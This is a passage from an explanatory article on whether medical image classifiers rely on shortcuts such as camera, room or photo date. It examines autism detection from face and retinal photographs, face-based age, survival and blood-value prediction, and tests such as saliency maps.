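The publishers established that the labels had no clinical basis and that nobody had documented consent. The idea that any network used a shortcut is an inference from how Piosenka gathered the photographs. The publishers did not show this or claim it in their notices.

The inference is natural because the two halves came from different places, as in the pooled collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Photographs on autism websites may differ from other pictures of children in size, compression, cropping or mood, and may show children of different ages or ethnic backgrounds. A random split would preserve these differences in the test set. Finding out whether a particular network used any of them would require testing that network.

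Bishop raises a problem that seems to point the other way. The children pose at different angles, in different light and with different expressions, and she argues that all this variation would make real facial differences much harder to detect. A simple model supports her. Suppose some facial measurement differs between autistic and other children by $d$ standard deviations on average, and follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. The AUROC for this measurement alone is

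$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For $d=0.5$ it is 0.64. If pose and lighting add enough random error to double the standard deviation, $d$ falls to 0.25 and the AUROC to 0.57.

The calculation assumes that pose and lighting vary in the same way in both halves. If photographs on autism websites also tend to be brighter, for example, and this adds 1.5 standard deviations to the gap, $d$ rises to 1.75 and the AUROC to 0.89. So Bishop's point is compatible with the suspicion of a shortcut. The more that variation in pose and lighting hides real differences between faces, the less likely a high score on these photographs is to come from the faces.

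Her argument has a limit, because networks trained on enough examples can recognise a face despite changes in angle and light. Uncontrolled photographs would therefore not necessarily hide a large difference. But experts do not expect a large difference. Bishop and Alvares both say that autism cannot be diagnosed from facial features, although Alvares considers the relationship between the two a valid subject for research.

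### A perfect score from retinal photographs

The second case has proper diagnoses. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied 958 children and adolescents at Severance Hospital in Seoul, half of them autistic. Using 1,890 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, they trained groups of five networks, averaged each group's output, and tested on children the networks had not seen. The mean AUROC was 1.00, as were sensitivity (the share of autistic children the networks flagged) and specificity (the share of other children they cleared). The result held with different splits of the data and when the researchers used only the four-year-olds.

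Kim and colleagues recruited the autistic children from the psychiatry department between April and October 2022, but for the controls they used photographs that the ophthalmology department had taken between December 2007 and February 2023. Most of the control photographs had printed panels at the edges with details such as the child's age, sex and examination date, so the researchers cropped the top and bottom 10% from every photograph before training.

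The autistic children and the controls were also photographed in different rooms. *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2024) quotes the study's description, in which caregivers accompanied the autistic children to a separate space that staff had made warm and familiar, while the controls were photographed in a general ophthalmology examination room. The article concludes that the networks obviously recognised the room.

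That conclusion is too confident, but the concern behind it is sound. Differences in camera, exposure or operator between two rooms can affect the colour and sharpness of the whole photograph. Cropping removes the printed text but not these effects. The panels also suggest that staff had saved or exported many of the control files differently. The age of the archive is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the archive includes controls from 2022, the networks distinguished those from the autistic children too, so they needed some cue other than the year.

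Thinking Person's Guide to Autism also argues that, because clinicians miss some autistic people, a real detector should have flagged at least one undiagnosed child among the 479 controls, yet the networks classified all of them as non-autistic. But the reported figures come from test sets containing 15% of the controls, or about 72 children. If 1% of controls had undiagnosed autism, a set of 72 would include none of them nearly half the time ($0.99^{72}\approx0.48$), so a perfect score doesn't prove that the networks copied the hospital's labels.

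### Accuracy between groups and within one group

Kim and colleagues also trained networks to predict how severe a child's autism was, using only photographs of autistic children. They measured severity with the ADOS-2, an assessment by a trained professional who observes the child, and the SRS-2, a questionnaire that a caregiver typically fills in. For each scale, the networks had to separate children above a cutoff from those below it.

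| What the networks had to separate | Photographs | Sources | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and controls | 1,890 | Two rooms, two recruitment periods | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
| Higher and lower severity on the ADOS-2 | 305 | Autistic group only | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| Higher and lower severity on the SRS-2 | 556 | Autistic group only | 0.44 (0.38–0.50) |

All the autistic children went through the same programme within seven months, so the networks could not use the room or the period to tell which of them had severe symptoms. Without those cues, the AUROC fell from perfect for autism to moderate for severity on one scale and no better than guessing on the other. The average uncertainty of the networks' predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.01 for autism to 1.0 for severity on the ADOS-2.

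One would expect this pattern if the networks had separated the two groups by how staff took the photographs, or if autism changed the retina in a way that had little to do with severity. A fair number of conditions are easy to detect but hard to grade. The severity task was also harder because a cutoff divides children with nearly equal scores, and because the networks had far fewer photographs to learn from. The number of photographs probably matters less than it seems, since the networks trained only on four-year-olds also did well.

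Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two severity results to the scales. A professional with ample time to administer the ADOS-2 is likely to judge severity more accurately than a caregiver filling in the SRS-2 questionnaire. That could explain why the SRS-2 result was worse, but the ADOS-2 result is uncertain. When the researchers set aside 10% of the children for testing instead of 15%, the AUROC was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.00.

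### The optic disc

Kim and colleagues made heat maps of the regions of the photographs that most affected the networks' output. The maps highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers then blacked out the photographs step by step, starting with the least important regions. Performance at detecting autism did not drop noticeably even with 95% of the picture removed. But to predict severity on the ADOS-2, the networks needed 70% of the picture to reach an AUROC of 0.70.

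Kim and colleagues conclude that the disc is crucial for telling the groups apart. The erasing test shows that a small region around the disc was enough, but a difference between cameras would also appear in that region, because colour balance and sharpness affect the disc as much as the rest of the retina. Similarly, a network could identify the hospital from most small regions of an X-ray. A more informative test would black out the disc and keep everything else, or keep only an equally small patch from elsewhere. If the AUROC stayed at 1.00 in either case, the shape of the disc could not explain the result.

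Kim and colleagues support the biological case with other studies as well as the heat maps. Several found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in the retinas of autistic people, and others found differences in the brain's visual pathways. Kim and colleagues also cite retinal abnormalities in mice with mutations in autism-associated genes. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Groundbreaking study highlights potential retinal marker* reports separate research linking autism to a visual pathway that begins in the retina and processes motion. That finding concerns how the retina functions, which a photograph may not show.

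An earlier study, *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020), compared retinal photographs of 23 autistic participants in Hong Kong with those of 23 controls of the same age and sex. The autistic participants' optic discs were about 7% wider on average, and a model that combined many features of the retina had an AUROC of 0.974.

The two studies support each other less than they appear to. Kim and colleagues argue that people with thinner nerve fibre layers tend to have smaller discs, which would suggest smaller discs in autism, but Lai and colleagues found larger ones. Lai and colleagues also drew their groups from different settings. The autistic participants came from three special-needs schools, where a research nurse was present on the day of the photography, and the controls came from an optometry clinic. The equipment may have been more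 uniform than in Seoul, since the paper names a single camera model.

The size of the effect is a bigger difficulty. The confidence intervals in Lai and colleagues' study imply that disc width differed by about 0.65 standard deviations. By the formula above, disc width alone would give an AUROC of about 0.68. Reaching 0.99 requires a gap of 3.3 standard deviations, which would take about 26 independent features, each as informative as disc width. A network can combine many features, and Smithsonian magazine's *This high schooler developed an AI tool to diagnose autism and ADHD* gives this as the reason a computer might succeed where a clinician can't. The same article describes the retinal differences as very subtle and heavily overlapping with the normal range. A perfect score based on such differences, in a region a twentieth the size of the picture, would be remarkable.

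Kim and colleagues controlled for several other explanations. The groups had the same mean age (7.8 years) and the same share of boys (81.8%), so the networks could not have used either trait to tell them apart. The researchers excluded children with eye diseases that might affect the retina, and they never put the same child in both the training and the test set. They acknowledge that they could not fully control for medication and that all the data came from one hospital, though they suggest that using a single hospital limited variation in how staff took the photographs. It would do so only if both groups went through the same process there.

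Kim and colleagues also tested the networks on 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public dataset. The networks were much less certain about these than about the study's own test photographs, which they take as a sign that the networks can recognise unfamiliar cases. But the public photographs differed from the study's own in both disease and source, so a network could have become less certain whether it relied on the retina or the camera.

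The perfect score is far higher than any measured difference in the retina would predict, so a difference in how staff took the photographs seems a more likely explanation for most of it. No independent team appears to have repeated the study under matched conditions, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

### A study that would decide the question

The most direct test would be to photograph 50 autistic and 50 other children in both of the original rooms on the same day, in random order, and run the existing networks on the 200 photographs without retraining them. If the networks detect autism in the retina, a child's score should be about the same in both rooms, and nearly all 200 predictions should be right. If they rely on differences between the rooms, they will classify the children in all 100 photographs from the dedicated room as autistic and those in the other 100 as not autistic,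 and half of the predictions will be wrong. They might also classify every child as autistic, which would point to the camera, because both rooms now have newer equipment than that used for most of the archive.

Researchers could run an easier check on the data they already have by limiting the controls in the test set to those the hospital photographed in 2022 with the same model of camera as the autistic children. This would remove the differences in year and camera, but not the difference in room.

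Neither test would rule out differences present in both rooms, such as medication or how steadily the child looks at the camera. To rule those out and learn whether the method is useful, researchers would need to recruit children whom doctors have referred for a developmental assessment. They would photograph all the children in the same way before anyone knows the diagnosis, so that staff cannot treat the two groups differently. Clinicians would then make the diagnosis without seeing the networks' scores. Many of the children without autism would have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or other conditions, and Kim and colleagues say that telling these apart from autism is the main remaining challenge.

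Alvares's requirements imply that a study of faces would need the same design, with a large, tightly controlled set of photographs, consent and confirmed diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, published in October 2026, comes closer to this than the Kaggle papers. Its researchers obtained parental consent and recorded 43 autistic and 49 other children with the same model of phone. But 81.4% of the autistic children were boys, compared with 55.1% of the others, so a network that recognised only a child's sex would have an AUROC of 0.63 on these children, by the formula for a yes-or-no cue.

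As with the knee X-rays, researchers should therefore also report how well such traits, the camera and the room predict the diagnosis on their own. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a 2026 study of retinal disease, screened its photographs for an obvious link between source and label, but cautions that passing the screen did not rule out shortcuts. Testing on photographs from a second hospital with another camera would be a further check, as long as that hospital also photographed both groups in the same way.

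Such a study could be fairly small. With 100 autistic and 100 other children, an AUROC of 0.68, roughly what disc width alone would give, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.75, narrow enough to distinguish a weak but real sign in the retina from both chance and the perfect score in Seoul.

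## Predicting age, survival and blood values from face photographs

Networks can also estimate age, survival and blood values from a face photograph. Studies of survival and blood values avoid one weakness of the Kaggle autism papers, because hospital records supply a date of death or a laboratory result for each patient. But a face reveals age, sex and weight, which predict survival and many blood values on their own. A clinic already has this information, so the photograph is useful only if it adds to it.

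### How the models are built

Before using FaceAge on any patient, Bontempi and colleagues trained it to estimate age from 56,304 pictures of actors, politicians and other well-known people, whom they assumed to be in average health. For people aged 60 and over, its estimates were off by about four years on average. If a 62-year-old patient gets an estimate of 70, the extra eight years may be an error, or the patient may have aged faster than most people. Researchers can't tell which from one patient, but they can check whether patients whose estimates are further above their actual age die sooner.

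*Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (Haugg, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system from the same research group. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the paper in October 2026. The researchers first trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture and so needs no labels, on more than 40 million faces. They then adapted it into two models. They trained FAHR-FaceAge to estimate age, using 749,935 public photographs. They trained FAHR-FaceSurvival on 34,389 photographs of Harvard radiotherapy patients, with a loss that penalised it for ranking the patients in the wrong order of survival.

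Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Facial Foundation Model for Clinical Biomarker Prediction and Real‐World Mobile Deployment*, built MedicalFaceFound in a similar way. The model learned to fill in missing parts of images, first using 14.2 million general pictures, then 1.16 million faces, and finally 88,489 photographs of patients at a Beijing hospital. The researchers then used data from 4,698 patients with hospital records to train and test 62 copies of the model, each predicting one measurement, such as cholesterol or haemoglobin.

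The training data for FaceAge and FAHR-FaceAge contained no records of patient deaths, so these models could not have learned to associate a certain ward or camera with high mortality. FAHR-FaceSurvival could have learned such an association, because using any cue in the Harvard photographs that correlated with early death would have lowered its training loss.

All of these studies compare patients with other patients, which improves on some earlier work. In *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected photographs of cancer patients but took their controls from a public dataset. They matched the groups by age and sex and filtered out the backgrounds. Differences in camera and lighting between the two sources would still affect how the faces look, so a classifier could use them to tell the groups apart, as with the pooled collections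 of COVID-19 X-rays.

### Celebrity photographs and clinic photographs

A network trained to estimate age from photographs learns to predict the average age of the people in its training set who look a certain way. Suppose that make-up, flattering light and cosmetic surgery make a typical 70-year-old actor look like an ordinary person of 66 (the numbers are invented). A network trained on actors learns to output 70 for that appearance, so it overestimates the age of an ordinary 66-year-old patient by four years, even if the patient is healthy. The same error would occur if actors looked younger because they were healthier than other people.

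Bontempi and colleagues' results suggest an offset of this kind. FaceAge's estimates exceeded true age by an average of 0.35 years in a public set of photographs of presumably healthy people and 4.79 years in cancer patients. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers work, announced that cancer patients appeared about five years older than they were. But clinic staff photographed the patients with ordinary cameras and without professional lighting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of illness from that of the photography.

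A fairer comparison uses 535 Harvard patients who had benign tumours or ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. Their median gap was 3.41 years, against 4.55 for patients with cancer. About three-quarters of the gap was therefore present without invasive cancer, which leaves 1.1 years. Patients with benign tumours alone had a gap of 1.95 years, which leaves 2.6. (The paper's summary gives the 4.79 years as a difference from the non-cancerous group, but its results section gives it as a difference from the patients' own ages.)

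Even the 1.1 years may not be due to cancer. The controls all came from Harvard, while 79% of the cancer patients came from a clinic in Maastricht, and the hospital can make a difference of more than 1.1 years. With FAHR-FaceAge, Haugg and colleagues found a median gap of 1.1 years at Harvard and 4.4 years in Maastricht. Bontempi and colleagues studied apparently almost the same group of Dutch patients, none of whom had metastases, while 27% of the patients in the Harvard test set did. If illness explained the difference, the Harvard patients should have looked older. Differences in cameras, lighting, smoking or sun exposure could explain why they didn't.

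Bárdos-Deák, Király and Kerepesi (2026), in *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, tested the opposite change, from standardised photographs to photographs of celebrities. They trained a network on mugshots of Illinois prisoners. Its age estimates were off by an average of 3.1 years on other prisoners, 4.6 years on a separate mugshot collection and 9.2 years on celebrities. The correlation between estimated and true age also fell, from 0.88 on the separate mugshots to 0.48 on the celebrities. The change in photographs therefore did more than shift every estimate by the same amount, which would have left the correlation unchanged. Wrong ages in the celebrity collection may account for part of the drop.

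### When an offset matters

A constant offset does not affect how well the age gap predicts death. Let $A_i$ be a patient's true age, $g_i$ the number of years by which the patient really looks older or younger, and $c$ the offset. The estimated age is then $A_i+g_i+c$, and the gap is $g_i+c$. The usual survival model (Cox regression) multiplies a baseline death rate $h_0(t)$ by a factor for each patient:

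$$h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta(g_i+c)+\gamma A_i}=\left[h_0(t)\,e^{\beta c}\right]e^{\beta g_i+\gamma A_i}.$$

The factor $e^{\beta c}$ is the same for every patient, so it becomes part of the baseline hazard. The patients' ranking and the hazard ratio, $e^{\beta}$, are the same whether $c$ is 0 or 5 years. Training on celebrities is therefore a reason to doubt that cancer patients look five years older, but not that older-looking patients die sooner.

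A fixed cutoff is still a problem, as it is when a hospital changes its scanner. FAHR-FaceAge estimated that 33.0% of the Harvard patients and 46.8% of the Maastricht patients were at least five years older than their actual age. A rule that sent all such patients for extra tests would select a much larger share of the Maastricht patients, though their cancers were generally less advanced.

The ranking changes if the offset depends on how ill the patient is. In an invented example, staff photograph 200 of 1,000 patients in bed, under a ceiling lamp that adds ten years to the age estimate. Within a year, 80 of these 200 die, as do 80 of the other 800. So half of the patients who die were photographed in bed, compared with 14% of the survivors (120 of 840). The formula for a yes-or-no cue then gives the age gap an AUROC of 0.68, even if every patient's face had aged at the same rate.

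Head position affects the accuracy of age estimates. A network that Bárdos-Deák and colleagues trained on mugshots was off by 2.5 years when people faced the camera and by up to 10.5 years when they turned away. A patient too weak to sit up straight might well be photographed at an angle.

Bontempi and colleagues have some evidence against a large offset of this kind. They compared FaceAge's gaps with performance status, a clinician's rating from 0 for fully active patients to 4 for those who can't leave their bed. If staff photographed frail patients in ways that made them look older, the gap should rise with the rating, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. In the Dutch data, however, only 18 of the 1,170 patients with a rating were at level 3 and none was at level 4, so the comparison includes few of the patients for whom the problem would be worst.

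### Survival beyond age and diagnosis

The adjusted hazard ratios in this table measure the link between face-based estimates and survival after accounting for other facts about the patient. The ratios are per ten years of estimated age or age gap for the age models, and per 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for FAHR-FaceSurvival.

| Model | Patients | Unadjusted hazard ratio | Adjusted hazard ratio | Adjustment |
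|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceAge | 4,906, Maastricht | 1.43 | 1.15 | Age, sex, type of tumour |
| FaceAge | 573 with chest tumours, Harvard | – | 1.15 | Clinical factors including stage, smoking and performance status |
| FAHR-FaceAge | 38,211, Harvard | 1.30 | 1.14 | Age, sex, race, cancer site, aim, year and technique of treatment |
| FAHR-FaceAge | 4,892, Maastricht | – | 1.13 | Age, sex, cancer site |
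| FAHR-FaceSurvival | 3,822, Harvard | 1.32 | 1.17 | Age, sex, race, cancer site, aim, year and technique of treatment |
| FAHR-FaceSurvival | 4,892, Maastricht | – | 1.09 | Age, sex, cancer site |

Adjustment removes much of each association, but not all of it. The remaining association is modest for the age models. In Dutch patients aged 60 and over, FAHR-FaceAge had an AUROC of 0.66 for predicting death within three months, compared with 0.64 for FaceAge and 0.63 for true age alone.

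FAHR-FaceSurvival looks much stronger. Its concordance index was 0.72 at Harvard, which means that in 72% of comparable pairs, the patient with the higher score died first. A similar network without the training on 40 million faces had an index of 0.66. More than half of the patients with scores above 0.9 died within 90 days. KSL, an American news outlet that covered the published version, reports that 52.5% of the 122 patients in this group died, compared with about 2% of the 975 patients with the lowest scores. If the published study used the same test set as the preprint, the 122 patients are about 3% of it. Haugg and colleagues also report that, after adjustment, mortality was more than three times as high in the top quarter of scores as in the bottom quarter, but the top quarter is a much larger group than the patients with scores above 0.9.

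Part of this performance comes from the diagnosis and stage of the disease, which doctors already have on file. The median score was 0.13 for benign conditions and ductal carcinoma in situ, 0.24 for cancer that had not spread, and 0.43 for metastatic cancer. A network that recognised advanced cancer from the face would get a good concordance index without giving an oncologist any new information.

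FAHR-FaceSurvival was also less informative in the Netherlands. If the hazard ratio holds over the whole scale, a Harvard patient with a score of 0.95 died at 4.1 times the rate of an otherwise similar patient with a score of 0.05, but a Dutch patient at only 2.1 times the rate. The hazard ratio for FAHR-FaceAge hardly changed between the two hospitals. This pattern is consistent with FAHR-FaceSurvival having learned some cues peculiar to Harvard, since only that model was trained on Harvard's photographs and deaths. However, the Dutch patients were also more alike, without metastatic disease, which could weaken the association. Their median score was 0.4, close to that of Harvard patients with metastatic cancer, so a cutoff chosen at Harvard would flag too many Dutch patients.

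### Cropping, equipment and hospital routines

FaceAge and MedicalFaceFound both isolate the face before making a prediction. This removes the bed and most of the room, but not an oxygen tube under the nose, the tape holding a feeding tube, or the light on the skin.

Xu and colleagues controlled the photography most tightly. Physicians who did not know the study's design photographed patients with neutral expressions in a quiet examination room, under direct light and against a white background. Patients removed accessories that covered the face. The software discarded everything outside the face, including text in the picture. Most patients were cardiology inpatients, so distinguishing inpatients from outpatients could not have improved the network's predictions much.

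The American and Dutch photographs varied more. Staff used several kinds of camera, and the backgrounds and patients' expressions differed between pictures. Staff routinely photographed all the patients at appointments before radiotherapy, so the pictures at least come from the same stage of care. Adjusting for the aim of treatment (cure or relief of symptoms) also removes some of the difference between sicker and healthier patients, but it does not identify those whom staff brought from a ward.

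Haugg and colleagues tested FAHR-FaceAge on pairs of public photographs of the same person. Its estimates did not change significantly with make-up, expression, lighting or face angle, or after a facelift or eyelid, eyebrow or facial bone surgery. Nose surgery raised them by 1.1 years. These results do not show whether FAHR-FaceSurvival relies on hospital cues, because they concern the age model, which had less opportunity to learn such cues, and because people in public photographs rarely wear oxygen tubes. Researchers could test the survival model by photographing the same patients with and without their tubes, or by measuring its accuracy in patients with no visible equipment.

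Raymond Mak, one of the senior researchers, told KSL that the survival model focuses on the bridge of the nose and the area under the eyes. He noted that Hippocrates described a sharp nose and sunken eyes as signs of approaching death. The network may be detecting this wasting, which is a sign of disease, but it could also be detecting glasses or oxygen tubes, which sit in or near the same areas of the face.

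### What a clinician already sees

Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine intelligence at the University of Surrey who was not involved in the FAHR-Face study, raised the main objection to it. In comments that KSL quoted, he called the link between appearance and survival convincing, but said the study could not show that the predictions add anything useful to doctors' own assessments of patients' health and fitness, because it had not measured those assessments. An experienced oncologist can also see signs of illness in a patient's face, such as wasting.

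Mass General Brigham claims that FaceAge outperformed clinicians at predicting short-term survival in patients near the end of life. The claim rests on a survey about 100 patients with metastatic cancer, which compared clinicians with a risk model that combined FaceAge with ten clinical facts, including performance status, the location of metastases and recent hospital admissions. When doctors had the photograph and the patient's chart, they predicted six-month survival with an AUROC of 0.74. With the model's help they reached 0.80, and the model alone reached 0.81. The survey would have needed to test a second version of the model without FaceAge to isolate the value of the photograph.

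Other results from the same group of patients suggest that most of the predictive power came from the clinical facts. The unadjusted hazard ratio for FaceAge was only 1.10 per decade, though adding FaceAge to a model with the clinical facts did significantly improve the fit (p = 0.020). Bontempi and colleagues also replaced true age with FaceAge in TEACHH, an established score for such patients, and the score then separated the risk groups slightly better. Median survival was 0.21 years instead of 0.24 in the high-risk group, a difference of about 11 days, and 2.2 years instead of 1.9 in the low-risk group.

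The best evidence that a photograph adds information to a clinician's rating comes from Lee, Haugg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*. They applied FaceAge to 670 patients aged 60 or over with early lung cancer. After adjustment for true age, sex, performance status (the clinician's rating), smoking, stage and tumour type, the death rate was 39% higher for each extra decade of estimated age (95% confidence interval 13% to 71%). Also adjusting for a measure of lung function barely changed this result. Performance status had a larger effect, with patients rated 2 or worse dying at 2.4 times the rate of the others.

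Lee and colleagues emphasise that true age, unlike FaceAge, was not significantly associated with survival in this model. That is partly a matter of how they wrote the model. If $A$ is true age and $F$ is FaceAge's estimate, then

$$aA+bF=(a+b)A+b(F-A),$$

so a model with age and FaceAge makes the same predictions as one with age and the gap between them. In the first form, the hazard ratio for true age was 1.04 per decade. In the second it was 1.45, which is 1.04 × 1.39 with rounding, and highly significant. Age still matters a great deal, but FaceAge's estimate already contains much of it.

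A measure with a significant hazard ratio can still predict individual outcomes poorly. The best age measure that Lee and colleagues tried, an average of FaceAge and an age calculated from lung function, had an AUROC of 0.61 for death within one year and 0.59 for death within two. The photograph seems to add something to a rough clinical rating, but the study did not compare it with the full judgement of a doctor who had examined the patient.

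Bober also objects to the term "biological age", because the network estimates age from appearance and doesn't measure any process of ageing. Bontempi and colleagues provide only very weak genetic evidence for the term. They tested 22 genes related to cell ageing in 146 lung cancer patients and linked one to FaceAge, at a threshold that allows a quarter of such findings to be false.

### Results by race

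FAHR-FaceAge's estimates correlated with true age at 0.81 in Black patients, 0.86 in white and Asian patients and 0.91 in Hispanic patients. The age gap separated patients by survival less clearly in Black and Hispanic patients than in white and Asian patients. For FAHR-FaceSurvival, the adjusted hazard ratio per 0.1 increase was 1.18 in white patients, 1.27 in Black patients and 1.29 in Asian patients. It was 5.35 in Hispanic patients, but the confidence interval, 0.93 to 30.73, is too wide to be informative.

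The Harvard test set was 87.6% white and included fewer than 200 Black patients, so these figures can't rule out substantial differences between groups. Even with similar hazard ratios, the same score could correspond to different risks in different groups. The Dutch clinic did not record ethnicity, 95% of Lee and colleagues' patients were white, and Xu and colleagues studied only people in China. In the mugshot study, which used a collection that was 93% male, the average error was 2.8 years for white men and 4.5 years for Black women. Wilbur Lam, a professor at Emory University who was not involved in FAHR-Face, told KSL that researchers still need to test how well it works for people with different skin colours, facial features and ages.

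### The rate of facial ageing

In a study published in April 2026, Harvard researchers measured how fast patients' faces appeared to age. They applied FaceAge to photographs of 2,276 radiotherapy patients taken at two visits and divided the change in estimated age by the time between visits. Patients whose faces aged faster had shorter median survival, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Face age could predict cancer survival*. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) reports that a young-looking face and slow facial ageing during treatment were both associated with better survival.

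Subtracting one estimate from the other removes any offset that stays the same for a patient, including the one from training on celebrities, but not the effect of changes between visits, such as a new camera or a patient who sat for the first photograph and lay down for the second.

Dividing by a short interval between visits also magnifies random errors. If each age estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of two years, and the visits are six months apart, the error in the rate has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2}/0.5$, or about 5.7 years per year. An extreme rate may reflect a short interval more than a change in the face. This noise would normally weaken a link between the rate and survival, unless sicker patients tend to return sooner.

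Some of the visible change may also come from weight loss, hair loss or drugs that make the face swell. These can predict survival because they accompany advanced disease or intensive treatment, which the treating doctor already knows about.

### Lifespan from portraits

In *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images*, Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025) tried to use portraits from Wikipedia to predict how many years people had left to live. On 5,672 selected faces, the average error was 4.79 years, compared with 7.80 years for predictions based on age and American death rates. The researchers conclude that their network uses visible signs beyond those of age.

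A simpler explanation is that the network may be detecting when a photograph was taken. Everyone in the collection had died by 2022, so a person photographed in 2010 had at most 12 years left, while anyone in the collection photographed in 1960 had lived at least another 30. A network that recognises the sharpness and colours of a recent digital camera can therefore predict a short remaining life without using the face. Kenneweg and colleagues acknowledge that high-quality pictures are more common for people who died recently and that this made the task easier.

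The prediction from age and death rates was also a weak baseline, because those rates describe the whole population, not people selected for having died by a certain year. The remaining lifespans had a mean of 11.6 years and a standard deviation of 11.9. The two are equal in an exponential distribution, and if the lifespans followed one, a model that gave everyone the same answer could have an average error of about 8.0 years. The prediction from age was hardly better. A fair test would compare the network with a prediction from age and the date of the photograph.

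### Blood values

MedicalFaceFound's 62 targets include age, height, weight and body mass index, which it predicted well. In four further groups of patients, the median correlation was 0.70 for these body measurements, 0.172 for all 62 targets and 0.03 for electrolytes such as sodium. The highest correlations for blood values were about 0.51 for haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), 0.48 for the red cell count, 0.44 for estimated kidney function and 0.43 for HDL cholesterol.

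Three of the four groups came from the hospital that supplied the training photographs or from a branch of it, and the fourth came from another hospital in Beijing. All the physicians followed the same protocol. The results held up over time and between photographers, but the study did not test very different cameras or populations.

A correlation of 0.48 accounts for 23% of the variation in a blood value. Estimating a patient's red cell count from the face would reduce the typical error by only about 12% compared with guessing the average for every patient. For a correlation of 0.172, the reduction is 1.5%.

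Much of the ability to predict blood values from faces could come from recognising age and sex. Men have more red cells than women, and the standard formula for kidney function includes both age and sex. Women made up 26.4% of the training group. If men and women differed in red cell count by 1.2 standard deviations (an assumed figure), the predictions of a network that recognised only sex would have a correlation of 0.47 with the count, almost exactly the value the researchers found.

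To check for this, Xu and colleagues first tested whether the face-based estimate improved a prediction from age, sex, height, weight and body mass index. It did so significantly for 43 of the 58 remaining targets in at least one of three groups of patients. They then removed the part of both the estimate and the laboratory value that those five facts could predict. What was left correlated significantly for 40 targets in at least one group. Only 20 targets passed the tests in all three groups. The researchers also repeated the analysis for eight measurements separately in men and women, among other subgroups, and the estimates remained informative in each, so the network does not rely on sex alone.

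These counts do not measure the size of the improvement, since even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant in a large group. Xu and colleagues also report that for 26 targets, the face-based estimate contributed a median of 65.8% of the variation that the combined model explained. If that model explained 10% of the variation in a target, the face-based estimate would account for about 6.6% of the total.

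The remaining signal might be a disease sign, such as pallor in anaemia. But the adjustment accounts for only five factors, and the researchers acknowledge that lifestyle, medication and other illnesses could also explain the signal. The adjustment may also not fully remove the effect of age if kidney function does not decline in a straight line as people get older.

### Cholesterol and heart disease

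The network's estimate of LDL cholesterol can differ from measured LDL. High LDL contributes to coronary stenosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. In Xu and colleagues' study, though, patients with stenosis had lower measured LDL because many of them took statins. Each standard deviation increase in measured LDL was associated with 27% lower odds of stenosis, while the same increase in the face-based estimate was associated with 45% higher odds.

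Xu and colleagues suggest that the estimate reflects a mixture of traits related to heart disease, not the patient's current LDL. It may therefore be a useful proxy for risk, but it would mislead a patient who wanted to know whether a statin was working, since the estimate could stay high after their LDL had fallen.

Researchers reported in 2020 that a network could detect coronary disease from face photographs. Xu and colleagues argue that their results help explain this, because faces carry information about blood values linked to the disease. They tested this on patients at the second Beijing hospital who had undergone angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. A model using age, sex, height, weight and four laboratory lipid values had an AUROC of 0.614 for stenosis. Replacing the laboratory values with face-based estimates gave 0.649, and using 16 face-based estimates gave 0.657.

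The confidence intervals overlap, so the face-based models may not be better. All three models include age, sex, height and weight, so measuring how much the face or the blood test contributes would require a fourth model that uses only those facts. Statins also make the laboratory values unusually weak predictors, which makes the face-based models look better by comparison. Among the fifth of patients with the lowest scores from the best model, 37% still had stenosis, so a low score would not justify skipping the examination. Fewer people in the general population would have the disease, but the model's accuracy there could also differ, because it was trained on patients whose doctors already suspected a heart problem.

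## Tests that reveal which cue a model uses

Accuracy alone does not reveal which cue a model relies on, so researchers have developed tests that look for the cue directly. Most studies skip them. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. They conclude that the majority of machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his questioner's posture.)

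### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of a picture most affected a network's output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SHAP covers patches of the picture in many combinations and measures the effect on the output. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids showing how strongly each feature is present at each position. Someone then checks whether the bright areas on the map coincide with the disease.

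A bright area in the wrong place is a good reason to suspect a shortcut. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network trained to detect an enlarged heart used pacemakers as well as the heart itself. People with an enlarged heart may be more likely to have a pacemaker, but the device is not a sign of the enlargement.

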